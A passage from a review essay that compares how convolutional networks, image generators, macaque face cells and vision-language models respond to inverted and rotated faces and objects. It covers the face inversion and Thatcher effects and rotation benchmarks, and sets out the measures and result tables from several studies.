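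A network trained on objects has usually seen some faces, because people appear in many photographs of other things. The ImageNet networks used by Zhao's team had probably seen unblurred faces. The team describe these networks as having no experience of human faces because ImageNet's curators have masked and blurred them, but the curators announced the blurring in 2021, when trained versions of such networks were already in circulation. The team excluded faces more convincingly in a second experiment, in which they trained networks from scratch on another collection after removing the pictures of people by hand. Four of the five designs still showed a face inversion effect in the sorting task. These networks were poor at the task, though, and mistook between 11% and 41% of ordinary objects for faces.

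Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed faces more thoroughly. They used software and two human raters to find every ImageNet picture with a human or primate face, including cartoons, and trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures. With a new classifier trained on its features, this face-deprived network identified 133 people with 69.3% accuracy, slightly better than an ordinary AlexNet (65.9%).

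The face-deprived network showed no inversion effect, while the ordinary AlexNet did. Xu's team measured this effect by response strength rather than accuracy. In each network, they took the two channels (the outputs of single filters) that responded most selectively to faces, and compared the average strength of their responses to 20 upright and 20 inverted faces. A channel can respond equally strongly to both orientations and still carry more information about a person's identity when the face is upright. The researchers had also chosen the channels using mostly upright faces, which favours channels that respond more strongly to upright faces, and the channels chosen in the deprived network were only weakly selective for faces.

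| Network | Face training added | Measure | Effect of inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, object-trained | Last layer, to recognise 30 people and 30 cups | Accuracy in recognising individuals | Not significantly larger for faces than cups |
| Tian and colleagues, face-trained | The same | The same | Larger for faces |
| Zhao and colleagues, object-trained | Last layer, to separate faces from objects | Accuracy in sorting | Lower scores for faces only |
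| Xu and colleagues, ordinary AlexNet | None for this test | Strength of response to faces | Weaker response to inverted faces |
| Xu and colleagues, face-deprived AlexNet | None for this test | The same | No significant difference |

Tian's and Xu's results for the ordinary AlexNet are compatible. Both teams used the trained version included in the software library PyTorch. Tian's team found that inversion reduced the network's accuracy for both faces and cups, but not disproportionately for faces. Xu's team did not test inverted objects, so they could not determine whether the effect for faces was disproportionate.

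Differences in task and measure therefore account for most of the conflict. Transfer learning makes the remaining evidence harder to interpret, because the retrained layer learns from thousands of upright faces. When a network labelled "object-trained" does worse on inverted faces, the cause may be the features it learned from objects or the upright faces it saw in retraining. A decisive test would be to retrain two identical copies of a face-deprived network to identify people, one from upright pictures and the other from inverted ones. If the effect reversed in the second copy, the retraining would be responsible. If both copies did better with upright faces, the features learned from objects would favour that orientation.

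### Rotating a network's whole visual world

Training images can also affect how well a network distinguishes the angles of simple lines and edges. People notice a small change in the angle of a line more easily when the line is close to vertical or horizontal than when it is diagonal. This is called the oblique effect, and many animals show it too. A common explanation is that vertical and horizontal edges are the most frequent in natural scenes, so the visual system devotes more of its limited capacity to them.

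Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, tested this explanation by rotating the training images. They made three versions of ImageNet, with the photographs turned by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees, and trained four VGG-16 networks on each. A round mask with soft edges hid the borders of the photographs so that they would not add strong lines to the images. They then tested the networks on pictures, each filtered to contain edges at only one angle.

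To measure how well a layer could distinguish nearby angles, they used Fisher information. For a single unit i in the network and an edge angle θ,

FIᵢ(θ) = (slope of the unit's average response at θ)² ÷ (variance of its response at θ).

A unit is informative when turning the edges slightly changes its response much more than switching between pictures with the same angle does. Suppose a unit's average response rises from 10 to 12 as the edges turn by 4 degrees, a slope of 0.5 per degree. If the variance among pictures with the same angle is 4, the Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance, 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.06. Henderson and Serences added up these values for all the units in a layer.

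Networks trained on upright photographs distinguished angles best near vertical and horizontal. In networks trained on rotated photographs, the best angles shifted by 22.5 or 45 degrees, matching the most common edges in their training sets. This result was less predictable than the reversal in networks trained on inverted faces, because a square grid of pixels looks the same after a half-turn but not after a turn of 22.5 or 45 degrees. The grid could therefore have favoured vertical and horizontal edges regardless of the training images. Untrained networks did have a weak bias of this kind in their later layers, but at the deepest layer the bias in a standard trained network was more than five times as large.

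In the deeper layers of that standard network, the information peaked about 5 degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal and dipped at exactly those angles. Many units there responded most strongly to exactly vertical or horizontal edges. A unit's response changes little around its maximum and most steeply on either side, so these units were most informative just off their preferred angle. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* also found that networks trained on ImageNet have a sensitivity to edge angles similar to people's.

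As with faces, an effect that training produces in a network may also have other causes in animals. Henderson and Serences cite experiments in which kittens and mice grew up seeing lines at only one angle. This changed which angles neurons in their visual cortex preferred, but animals raised with only diagonal lines still had some neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal lines.

A preference for certain edge angles cannot explain the face inversion effect, because horizontal and vertical edges keep the same angle when a face is turned upside down. A network that does worse on upside-down faces must have learned something about which features belong above which others.

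## Comparing the representations inside networks and brains

### Equal scores from different representations

Two networks can recognise faces about equally well and still represent inverted faces in quite different ways. Tian and colleagues found such a pair among the networks they retrained to recognise 30 people and 30 cups: VGG-Face, a VGG-16 first trained to identify 2,622 people, and an AlexNet first trained on objects. VGG-Face chose the correct one of the 60 labels for 67.8% of new pictures, and AlexNet did so for 69%.

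VGG-Face and AlexNet made different kinds of mistakes on inverted faces. VGG-Face labelled every upright face as a person but 83% of the inverted faces as cups. AlexNet labelled 99.7% of the inverted faces as people, though not always as the right person.

Tian's team tested an old idea that the human brain processes upright faces with a specialised face system and inverted ones with its general object system. Brain imaging supports this only in part. One area responds more strongly to upright faces and an object area responds more strongly to inverted ones, but each area responds to both kinds of face, and the two areas may influence each other. VGG-Face has no separate object system that could interfere.

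To see how VGG-Face represented the pictures, the team averaged its responses to 50 upright pictures of each person or cup, and separately to 50 inverted ones. They then correlated these averages across the units of each layer. The table gives the results for the last three layers, which are fully connected (each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer).

| Average correlation in VGG-Face between | Third-last layer | Second-last layer | Last layer (retrained) |
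|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, upright | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Different people, inverted | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Different cups | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Inverted faces and cups | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Inverted faces and upright faces | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Before the last layer, inverted faces produced patterns far more like those for cups than those for upright faces. The patterns for different inverted faces also closely resembled each other, so these layers contained much less information about the identity of an inverted face. In AlexNet, by contrast, upright and inverted faces produced very similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.86 in the third-to-last layer.

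Tian and colleagues conclude that a pure face system represents inverted faces as objects. But they tested no objects other than cups, and VGG-Face had learned nothing about cups before it was retrained. The network may respond similarly to anything other than an upright face, in which case its representations of inverted faces would also resemble those of houses, scrambled pictures or noise. In the retrained layer, inverted faces formed a separate group, slightly closer to upright faces than to cups. The comparison with people is also loose, because people do not mistake inverted faces for cups.

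### The Thatcher index

The Thatcher effect allows a finer test, because an ordinary face and its altered copy differ only in the eyes and mouth. People notice this difference more easily when the faces are upright. If more noticeable differences correspond to larger distances between representations, the representations of the two faces should be further apart when the faces are upright than when they are inverted.

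Jacob and colleagues turned this prediction into a number. Let d_upright be the distance between the ordinary and altered faces when both are upright, and d_inverted the distance when both are upside down. The Thatcher index is

T = (d_upright − d_inverted) ÷ (d_upright + d_inverted).

The numerator is positive if inversion brings the two faces closer together. Dividing by the sum removes the scale, so layers can be compared even though they differ in how many units they have and how strongly those units respond. If the upright distance in one layer is 12 and the inverted distance is 8, the index is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. A layer with distances of 120 and 80 has the same index, because its upright distance is also one and a half times the inverted one.

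If a representation is simply the list of pixel brightnesses, the index is exactly zero. The squared distance between two pictures a and b is then

d² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. Turning both pictures upside down moves each pixel to the same new place in both, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order. For example, take a picture with only four pixels in a column, with brightnesses 1, 3, 7 and 2, and an altered copy with 3, 1, 7 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 4, 0 and 0. Upside down, they are 0, 0, 4 and 4. The distance is √8 both times.

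Inversion does not change how much the two pictures differ, so a positive index has to come from the network's processing. The index is also zero for any representation that is invariant to inversion, and for any that inversion only reorders, such as the histogram of oriented gradients.

Jacob's team calculated the index for 20 faces in every layer of three networks with the VGG-16 design. They found no Thatcher effect in the network with random weights. In VGG-Face, the index rose steadily through the layers and stayed high to the end. The object-trained network had a positive index in some later convolutional layers and the first fully connected layers, but a slightly negative index in the last two layers.

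Whether object training produces a Thatcher effect therefore depends on which layer is examined. The researchers counted an effect only if it was present in the last fully connected layer, which the network uses to classify the picture. By that rule, only one of the five object-trained networks they tested, GoogLeNet, showed the Thatcher effect. Their abstract nevertheless lists it among the properties that appear after object training. They have no firm explanation for why the effect disappears in the final layers. One possibility is that a network gains nothing by keeping details of the eyes and mouth when it only has to name objects.

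Tian's correlations suggest another reason for caution about the high index in VGG-Face. The network represents all inverted faces similarly, so inversion should bring almost any two faces closer together, including an ordinary face and its Thatcher version. The index may therefore reflect this general effect of inversion rather than anything specific to flipped eyes and mouths. Calculating the same index for pairs of different people would test this. If it were just as high, the Thatcher faces would have added no new information.

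The size of the human index is also uncertain. Jacob's team took it from an earlier study in which people rated the similarity of other faces from 1 to 7, and subtracted each rating from 7 to get a distance. The number they subtracted from affects the index. Distances of 4 and 2 give an index of 0.33, but subtracting from 8 would make the distances 5 and 3 and the index 0.25. Comparing the sign of the index between people and networks is therefore safer than comparing its exact size.

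### Sensitivity to the spacing of features

Diamond and Carey explained the inversion effect as a loss of sensitivity to the spacing between facial features. This explanation could apply to networks only if they were sensitive to spacing in upright faces, which was uncertain because many object-trained networks rely heavily on texture.

Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two face-trained networks of different designs. They edited photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or mouth with those of one of two other women. They then measured the cosine distance between opposite versions of the same face, such as those with close-set and wide-set eyes.

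Spacing changes moved the embeddings further than feature changes did in both networks, especially when the mouth moved. The pairs that differed most in one network also tended to differ most in the other (r = 0.92 across 192 pairs). However, the spacing changes also altered the pictures themselves more than the feature changes did. The experimenter adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, with no fixed limit on its size.

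To allow for this, Strehle and her co-authors compared distances between the embeddings with distances between the raw pixels. Spacing changes produced larger distances in the embeddings than in the pixels, while feature changes produced about the same distances in both. They concluded that the networks enhance information about spacing and leave information about features unchanged.

The second part of that conclusion is too strong. Pixel values are never negative, so the cosine distance between two photographs is usually small, while embeddings can point in any direction. Equal distances between pixels and between embeddings therefore do not mean that the networks left the features unchanged. The shift in favour of spacing is better supported, because the same networks processed both kinds of change.

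The study included only upright faces and no human participants. Turning the same 192 pairs upside down would test Diamond and Carey's idea directly. If it applies to these networks, inversion should shrink the distances for spacing changes more than those for feature changes.

### How image generators respond to Thatcher faces

The networks discussed so far label pictures or tell people apart. Networks that learn to generate pictures provide a different measure of how unusual a face is. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 16 image generators and 9 video generators on Thatcher faces and compared the results with people's judgments.

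A common way to train an image generator is to add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise or, in some models, a related quantity. The squared error of the prediction is the loss. A network tends to predict better on pictures like those it was trained on, so a low loss is a rough sign that the network assigns the picture a high probability.

Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouths in 140 photographs of faces, then rotated both the originals and the altered copies by 180 degrees. This gave 280 pairs, half upright and half inverted. For each picture, Fukiage averaged the loss over 20 patterns of noise at each of 100 noise levels, or 50 levels for the video generators, which received the photograph as a short motionless clip. The score for a pair was

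u = L(altered) − L(original),

where L is the average loss. Both pictures received the same noise, so a positive score means that the altered face was harder to predict.

The subtraction is essential because the loss for a single picture depends heavily on its complexity. Single-picture losses had little relation to people's ratings of the same pictures. In a separate test with computer-generated scenes, removing a shadow made a scene physically wrong but lowered the loss, because the simpler picture was easier to predict. Flipping the eyes and mouth avoids most of this problem because it keeps nearly all of the original content.

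The human scores came from 143 people, who rated how natural each picture looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Each picture received about 36 ratings, and nobody saw the same face in both orientations. The score for a pair was the original's average rating minus the altered copy's. Participants knew that the eyes and mouths might be altered, which probably helped them spot the changes in inverted faces.

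Losses and ratings have different units, so Fukiage divided each average score by the standard deviation of the scores across all 280 pairs. The result is called sensitivity. The last column of the table applies the Thatcher index formula to these sensitivities. The standard deviation cancels out, leaving only the relative effect of inversion.

| | Upright | Inverted | (Upright − inverted) ÷ (upright + inverted) |
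|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| All 25 generators (median) | 2.24 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Five generators that best matched people (median) | 2.44 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Inversion reduced sensitivity by almost the same proportion in the generators as in people. Maps of the loss showed that it rose mainly around the eyes and mouth of upright faces, and much less when the faces were inverted.

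The generators' scores also correlated with how unnatural people found each of the 280 pairs, with a median correlation of .747 and a maximum of .841. Much of this agreement comes from the difference between upright and inverted faces. The human averages of 2.73 and 1.09 each lie 0.82 standard deviations from their midpoint, so orientation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the human scores (0.82² = 0.67). The generators' median sensitivities lie 0.70 standard deviations from their midpoint. A generator with those sensitivities would reach a correlation of about 0.57 (0.82 × 0.70) even if its scores were unrelated to people's within each orientation.

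Fukiage checked this by subtracting the average for each orientation from the scores. The median correlation fell to .411 and the maximum to .534, but all 25 correlations remained positive. The losses therefore follow differences between individual faces, though less closely than the overall figures suggest.

### Generators trained only on ImageNet

Most of the generators were trained on very large collections of images, which makes it hard to say what produced the effect. Three versions of a generator called JiT were trained only on ImageNet. Their agreement with people increased with model size, and the largest version reached a correlation of .577. That is well below the median for all 25 generators, but it shows that a generator can match people to some extent without training on a special collection of faces.

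Fukiage's experiment doesn't show that a generator can do so without seeing faces, because ImageNet includes many. Training JiT on Xu and colleagues' face-free version of ImageNet would show whether those incidental faces matter. They probably do, since networks trained on inverted faces do better on inverted faces. Fukiage tested only models that were already trained, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training pictures from that of the models' design.

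### Why generators matched people better than encoders

Fukiage also tested 12 image encoders, which turn a picture into an embedding without generating anything. The score for a pair was the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered faces, much as in the Thatcher index. For each encoder, Fukiage used the layer that agreed best with people, which gave the encoders an advantage. Even so, the five best encoders had a median correlation of .660, compared with .816 for the five best generators.

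The encoders added little to what the generators already predicted about these faces. The generators' correlation with the human scores was still .676 with an encoder's scores held constant, while the encoders' correlation was only .130 with a generator's scores held constant.

One explanation is that learning to generate pictures produces more human-like representations. Another is that participants judged naturalness, and the difference in loss is closer to that judgment than an embedding distance, which measures how much a picture has changed but not whether the change made it less natural. The models also differed in size, design and training pictures. Some generators had received extra training based on human preferences, but this cannot be essential, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached .825 without it.

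Fukiage acknowledges that tests of finished models cannot separate these causes. Scoring the generators by distances between their own internal embeddings would partly solve this problem. If their advantage then disappeared, it would have come from the measure rather than from what the generators had learned.

In 20 of the 25 generators, sensitivity to the altered faces peaked at a lower noise level than agreement with people did. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so people's judgments may depend more on overall layout than on the details that raise the loss most.

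A model can reproduce the Thatcher effect and agree with people about faces, yet agree with them less about other pictures. In Fukiage's second test, which used 288 pairs of rendered scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or lighting, the median correlation was only .334. People found even a slight mismatch between the colour of an object and its reflection very unnatural, while the generators hardly responded to it.

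### A neural code that changes during the response

The brain's response to a picture can change within a fraction of a second, though comparisons with networks usually treat it as a single pattern. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from two face areas in the temporal lobes of macaques. As in the recordings of responses to bodies, the animals only had to keep looking at a small spot. They saw more than a thousand photographs of human faces and 1,392 of objects, each for 150 milliseconds.

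The researchers described each picture by 60 numbers taken from a layer of AlexNet. They then worked out how much each number contributed to a cell's response:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀.

Here r is the predicted response relative to the cell's average, the f values describe the picture, and the c values are the cell's weights. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in this 60-dimensional space along which its response increases most. If a cell uses one fixed code, its axis should be the same whether the researchers calculate it from faces or from objects.

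From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two axes roughly agreed. Both pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, which is useful for detecting a face. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed, taking less than 20 milliseconds to do so. It reversed direction in the two main dimensions of the space in 62% of the cells in one area and 57% in the other. The cells also became sensitive to new differences between individual faces. The axis for objects stayed the same throughout.

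The researchers then tried to reconstruct the faces from the cells' activity. A decoder fitted to late responses worked reasonably well on other late responses but failed completely on early ones, and one fitted to early responses worked only on early ones. With enough cells, the researchers could identify individuals better from late responses than from early ones. The switch happened first in the area further back, so feedback from the area in front cannot have started it. Shi and his co-authors suspect that connections among neighbouring cells cause it, and they reproduced the reversal in a simulated network whose units inhibit one another.

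AlexNet and VGG-16 are feedforward networks, so signals pass through them once, from the first layer to the last. Each unit gives one response to each picture, so it cannot switch codes partway through. When the researchers treated AlexNet's units as if they were brain cells, the axes for faces and objects were correlated, unlike those of the real cells. A feedforward network might contain both codes in different layers but would not reproduce the switch within a single cell.

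Averaging brain activity over the whole response mixes the two codes, so a network could match the early response well and the late one badly and still get a moderate score. Researchers therefore need to compare each layer with brain activity over short periods. AlexNet's features remain useful for this because they predicted part of the cells' responses both before and after the switch, but with different weights.

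The recordings also suggest a possible cause of the inversion effect. If inverted faces produce the early response but not the switch, an animal could detect an inverted face and still have difficulty identifying it. Shi's team did not show the monkeys inverted faces, so this is a guess. They did find that a strong response is not enough to cause the switch, since pictures of animal bodies without faces drove the cells more strongly than some faces did but did not trigger it.

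### When different models predict the same distances

A network whose distances match people's judgments may still work quite differently from people. For example, rotating the whole embedding space changes the numbers in the embeddings but none of the distances. Matching distances therefore show that two systems arrange the pictures similarly, but not that they use the same features or reach that arrangement by the same steps.

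In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six VGG-16 networks for different purposes, including identifying people, naming objects, reconstructing pictures, and inferring the shape, surface and lighting of a computer-generated face. They also asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two looked. On randomly chosen faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted people's rankings about equally well, despite their different training.

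The researchers then created pairs of faces for which the networks predicted different rankings. On these pairs, two of the networks trained on computer-generated faces did significantly worse than the other four. Which network did best also depended on the type of picture. Across all the tests, three networks did best, with no statistically significant difference between them: the one that inferred shape and lighting, one that identified people from photographs, and the one that named objects. None of them fully accounted for people's judgments.

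Distances are more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing between trained networks that all show the Thatcher effect. The index is zero for pixels, so the effect is not already present in the pictures, and Jacob's random network shows that the VGG-16 design does not produce it without training.

Guo and colleagues did not test inverted faces, but their method would be well suited to doing so. Researchers could take two networks that lose the same amount of accuracy when faces are inverted, find pairs of inverted faces that the networks rank differently, and ask people to rank the same pairs.

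## How trained vision models perform on rotated images

Researchers use three kinds of task to test trained vision models on rotation. In the first, the model identifies what a rotated picture shows, such as an upside-down mug. In the second, it states how far the picture has been rotated, such as 180 degrees. In the third, it sees only the upright picture and predicts what would be visible after a rotation.

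A model's low score on one task is weak evidence about its performance on others. For example, a representation that stays the same when a mug is rotated is enough to recognise the mug but not to identify its rotation, and training on object labels rewards only recognition.

### Recognising objects at unusual angles

In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues studied how small rotations and shifts affect image classifiers, networks that choose one label for a picture. The classifiers lost accuracy on rotated photographs, and adding rotated copies to the training set helped only a little, according to the summary in *Which Way Is Up?* (Shi and Gong, 2026). That year, Alcorn and colleagues placed computer models of objects in unusual poses and found that two popular classifiers, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, mislabeled the objects in most of the poses.

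Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test with 38 newer networks. They used detailed 3D models of 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a mountain bike, and rotated each about one axis at a time in front of three backgrounds. This gave 27,540 pictures. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, so the objects themselves were not hard to recognise.

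Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5% to 45.5% and averaging 29.5%. Even the best network confused a tank with a shield, a bicycle with a unicycle and a cannon with a harp. Abbas and Deny thought a person would avoid most of these mistakes, but they judged this by looking at the pictures, not by testing people.

Networks trained on more pictures generally coped better with rotation. Those trained on ImageNet's standard set did worst as a group, and EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million pictures by a method called Noisy Student, had the smallest drop in performance. But a smaller network trained by the same method on the same pictures did no better than many networks trained on far fewer, and the SWAG networks, trained on 3.6 billion pictures, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Noisy Student training also included rotated and slanted copies of the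 pictures, while SWAG training used only cropping and flipping. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more pictures from the effect of more varied orientations.

Abbas and Deny also found that most networks were only slightly less accurate on objects rotated in depth than on objects rotated in the image plane. For rotation in depth, accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees, where many objects show an unfamiliar side.

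Accuracy on rotated objects depends partly on the background. Turning only the object leaves the background upright, whereas image-plane rotation turns both. When the researchers turned the whole picture, the weaker networks did worse and the best ones did better than when only the object turned. The weaker networks seem to have relied on the upright background, since their accuracy also fell when only the background turned. The best networks did better with a plain grey background than with a natural one, which suggests that the mismatch between an upright scene and a tilted object was part of their difficulty.

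Networks lost more accuracy when objects were changed in several ways at once. Rotating objects about all three axes and also resizing them lowered accuracy by between 24.5% and 78.2%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies for each change alone predicted the combined result. For example, a network that is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones would be right on about 72% of objects with both changes. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a network look safer than it would be in use.

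The losses were much smaller with real objects. The researchers took about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these frames averaged 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. The frames probably contained fewer extreme poses, because someone who walks around a bench never sees it from below or upside down.

### Matching a picture to its rotated copy

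Many recent tests use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed such models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The second picture was a rotated copy of either the first or a different picture, so the task partly tested recognition.

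GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92.7% of the time. On sketches of the same kinds of object, they scored 92.3% and 86.5%. The high scores for photographs do not show that the models identified the rotation, because a model could often answer correctly just by recognizing that one picture showed a dog and the other a guitar.

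The smaller open models scored close to 50%, although they were not guessing at random. Qwen3-VL-8B almost always answered "no", rejecting every false pair of photographs and accepting only 0.5% of the true ones. The models also did better when asked whether both pictures showed the same object, so some of their errors come from how they interpret a question about rotation.

Both of the stronger models did worse on single letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees than on photographs. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content instead of comparing shapes. Within a collection of 50 scripts, models did better on familiar ones such as Latin. But familiarity cannot explain why GPT-5.2 scored higher on the whole collection (75.6%), which includes many rare scripts, than on English letters in Times New Roman (74.3%) or handwritten English (67.8%). The letters and photographs were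 also rotated differently, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of content.

### Naming the rotation

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked vision-language models to identify how far a photograph had been rotated. They cropped the photographs to squares, so that the shape gave no clue to the rotation, and turned each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model chose among these four angles, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for 50 photographs, most of which an annotator chose because the clues to their orientation were subtle. The models answered without instructions to reason step by step.

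| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 70% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% | 53% |
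| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 43% |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Nearly all the models correctly identified upright pictures, but a model can do this by calling every picture upright, as Molmo did when it scored 100%. Upside-down pictures are a better test because that strategy fails on them. The OpenAI models and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified at least 70% of these. No model was reliable on both kinds of sideways picture.

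Part of the difficulty is telling clockwise from counter-clockwise. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to say only which way a sideways picture had been turned. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 507 of 600 pictures, although half had been turned clockwise. GPT-5 did much better on a similar test, getting 78 of 100 right. If direction were its only problem, it should also have identified about 78% of the sideways pictures correctly when choosing among all four orientations. It identified 55% with the same encouragement to reason step by step, so it must also have mistaken some sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

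Niu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures rotated 270 degrees from 21% to 86% by combining its answers for four versions of each picture. Their program turns the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks about each version separately, subtracts the extra turn from each answer, and takes a majority vote. One of the four versions is upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o usually names both correctly. Both answers then give 270 degrees after the subtraction, so 270 tends to win the vote. The method takes four times as many questions and works only if the picture must be at one of four known angles.

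Extra training to name the rotation of 1,000 other photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. On sideways pictures, its accuracy repeatedly rose at 90 degrees while falling at 270, then fell at 90 while rising at 270.

Estimating rotation was even harder when the pictures could be at any angle from 0 to 359 degrees. GPT-4o's answers were off by an average of 61 degrees and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 89. Random answers would be off by 90 degrees on average.

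These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are generally better at understanding images. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed to solve a year earlier, though it compared their geometric reasoning to that of young children. These were general image problems, so the results do not show how much better the newer models would do on RotBench.

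### Reading eye charts

A simpler test of orientation uses the tumbling-E eye chart, which was made for patients who can't read and consists entirely of the letter E pointing left, right, up or down. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, uploaded such charts to the chat apps of four companies. In four of the charts, all 61 letters pointed the same way, and in two the directions were mixed. The researchers tested each app in its normal mode and in a slower "thinking" mode. They did not always record the exact version of the model, so the scores describe the apps as they were around mid-2026.

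| App | All charts, normal | All charts, thinking | Chart with every E pointing up, normal | The same, thinking | Commonest wrong answer, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% | Right (53% of errors) |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% | Down (80%) |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% | Right (73%) |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | Right (59%) |

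An overall score hides differences between directions. In normal mode, Claude read the charts pointing left and down almost perfectly but called every letter on the chart pointing up "down". Gemini did well on the chart pointing right but failed on the other three.

Despite these failures, the apps may still have been able to detect which way a letter pointed. Claude scored 98.7% on the mixed charts, so it must have read most of the up-facing letters correctly if they made up a reasonable share of those charts. Gemini scored 68.1% on the mixed charts after failing almost completely on three of the uniform ones. This may be because a page of identical letters leads the model to choose a single answer for the whole page, while contrast between neighbouring letters helps it.

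The apps usually gave all the letters on a uniform chart the same label, so the chart's 61 letters amount to little more than one decision. Wasif and colleagues count each letter separately, which gives 50,420 judgments and very narrow margins of error. The number of charts read, 920, better reflects how much evidence there is.

Claude's accuracy in identifying the direction of an E also depended on how it was accessed and how detailed the instructions were. With instructions that explained how to work out the direction, it scored 98.6% through the developer programming interface (API) but only 71.7% in the normal mode of the chat app. With shorter instructions, it scored 50.1% through the API and about 80% in the app. The study presents the first gap as a weakness of the app, but neither route was better overall, and a score from one does not apply to the other.

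### Judging how far an object has turned

Depth rotation is a different problem because the model has to compare two views that share only some of their visible surface. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 12 vision-language models pairs of photographs of products on a turntable. They removed objects that look similar from several sides because the question has no single answer for them.

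| Task | Guessing | People | GPT-5.4 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50% | 100% | 97.9% | 87.8% |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 93.3% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 33.3% | 88.9% | 53.1% | 40.5% |
| By which of nine angles? | 11.1% | 56.5% | 34.6% | 21.7% |

The models could tell that an object had turned, but were poor at judging how far. People also struggled to choose the exact angle, but their errors were usually small, such as answering 45 degrees instead of 30. Three open models that the team examined closely instead chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 91.8% to 99.6% of cases, although these were the right answers only a third of the time. A model that got those three angles right and missed all the others would score 33.3%, so GPT-5.4's score of 34.6% is not clear evidence of finer judgment.

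Rotation about several axes is harder to picture. In a standard test, students see an object before and after a rotation, then choose which of five options shows a second object rotated the same way. Guessing would give 20%, and in earlier research GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 16.7% and 23.3%. Monjoree and Yan (2026), in *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, gave the test to GPT-5.6. It did considerably better when they drew coordinate axes on the pictures and told it to follow fixed steps, such as tracking a notch from one face of the object to another. The steps without the axes helped only a little. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth over three percentage points.

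*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) found the same contrast between coarse and fine judgments across 24 models. Most of the models did poorly, especially on questions that required detail.

Models can also learn to report orientation as a set of numbers. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate a described object, such as a particular chair, and give the direction it faces. A wrong plus or minus sign can reverse the predicted direction even if every digit is right, so they gave the model separate symbols for the signs and added a training penalty that grows with the angle of the error. They also scored symmetrical objects differently. A plain bottle looks the same from every side, so no prediction about which side faces forward should count as wrong. The trained model did substantially better than earlier vision-language models, which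 suggests that ordinary training had left much of this ability undeveloped.

### Predicting a rotated picture

In the third kind of task, the model never sees the rotated picture. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models a short string of characters and asked how it would read after a 180-degree rotation. The rotation turns each character upside down and reverses their order, so "W6" would become "9M".

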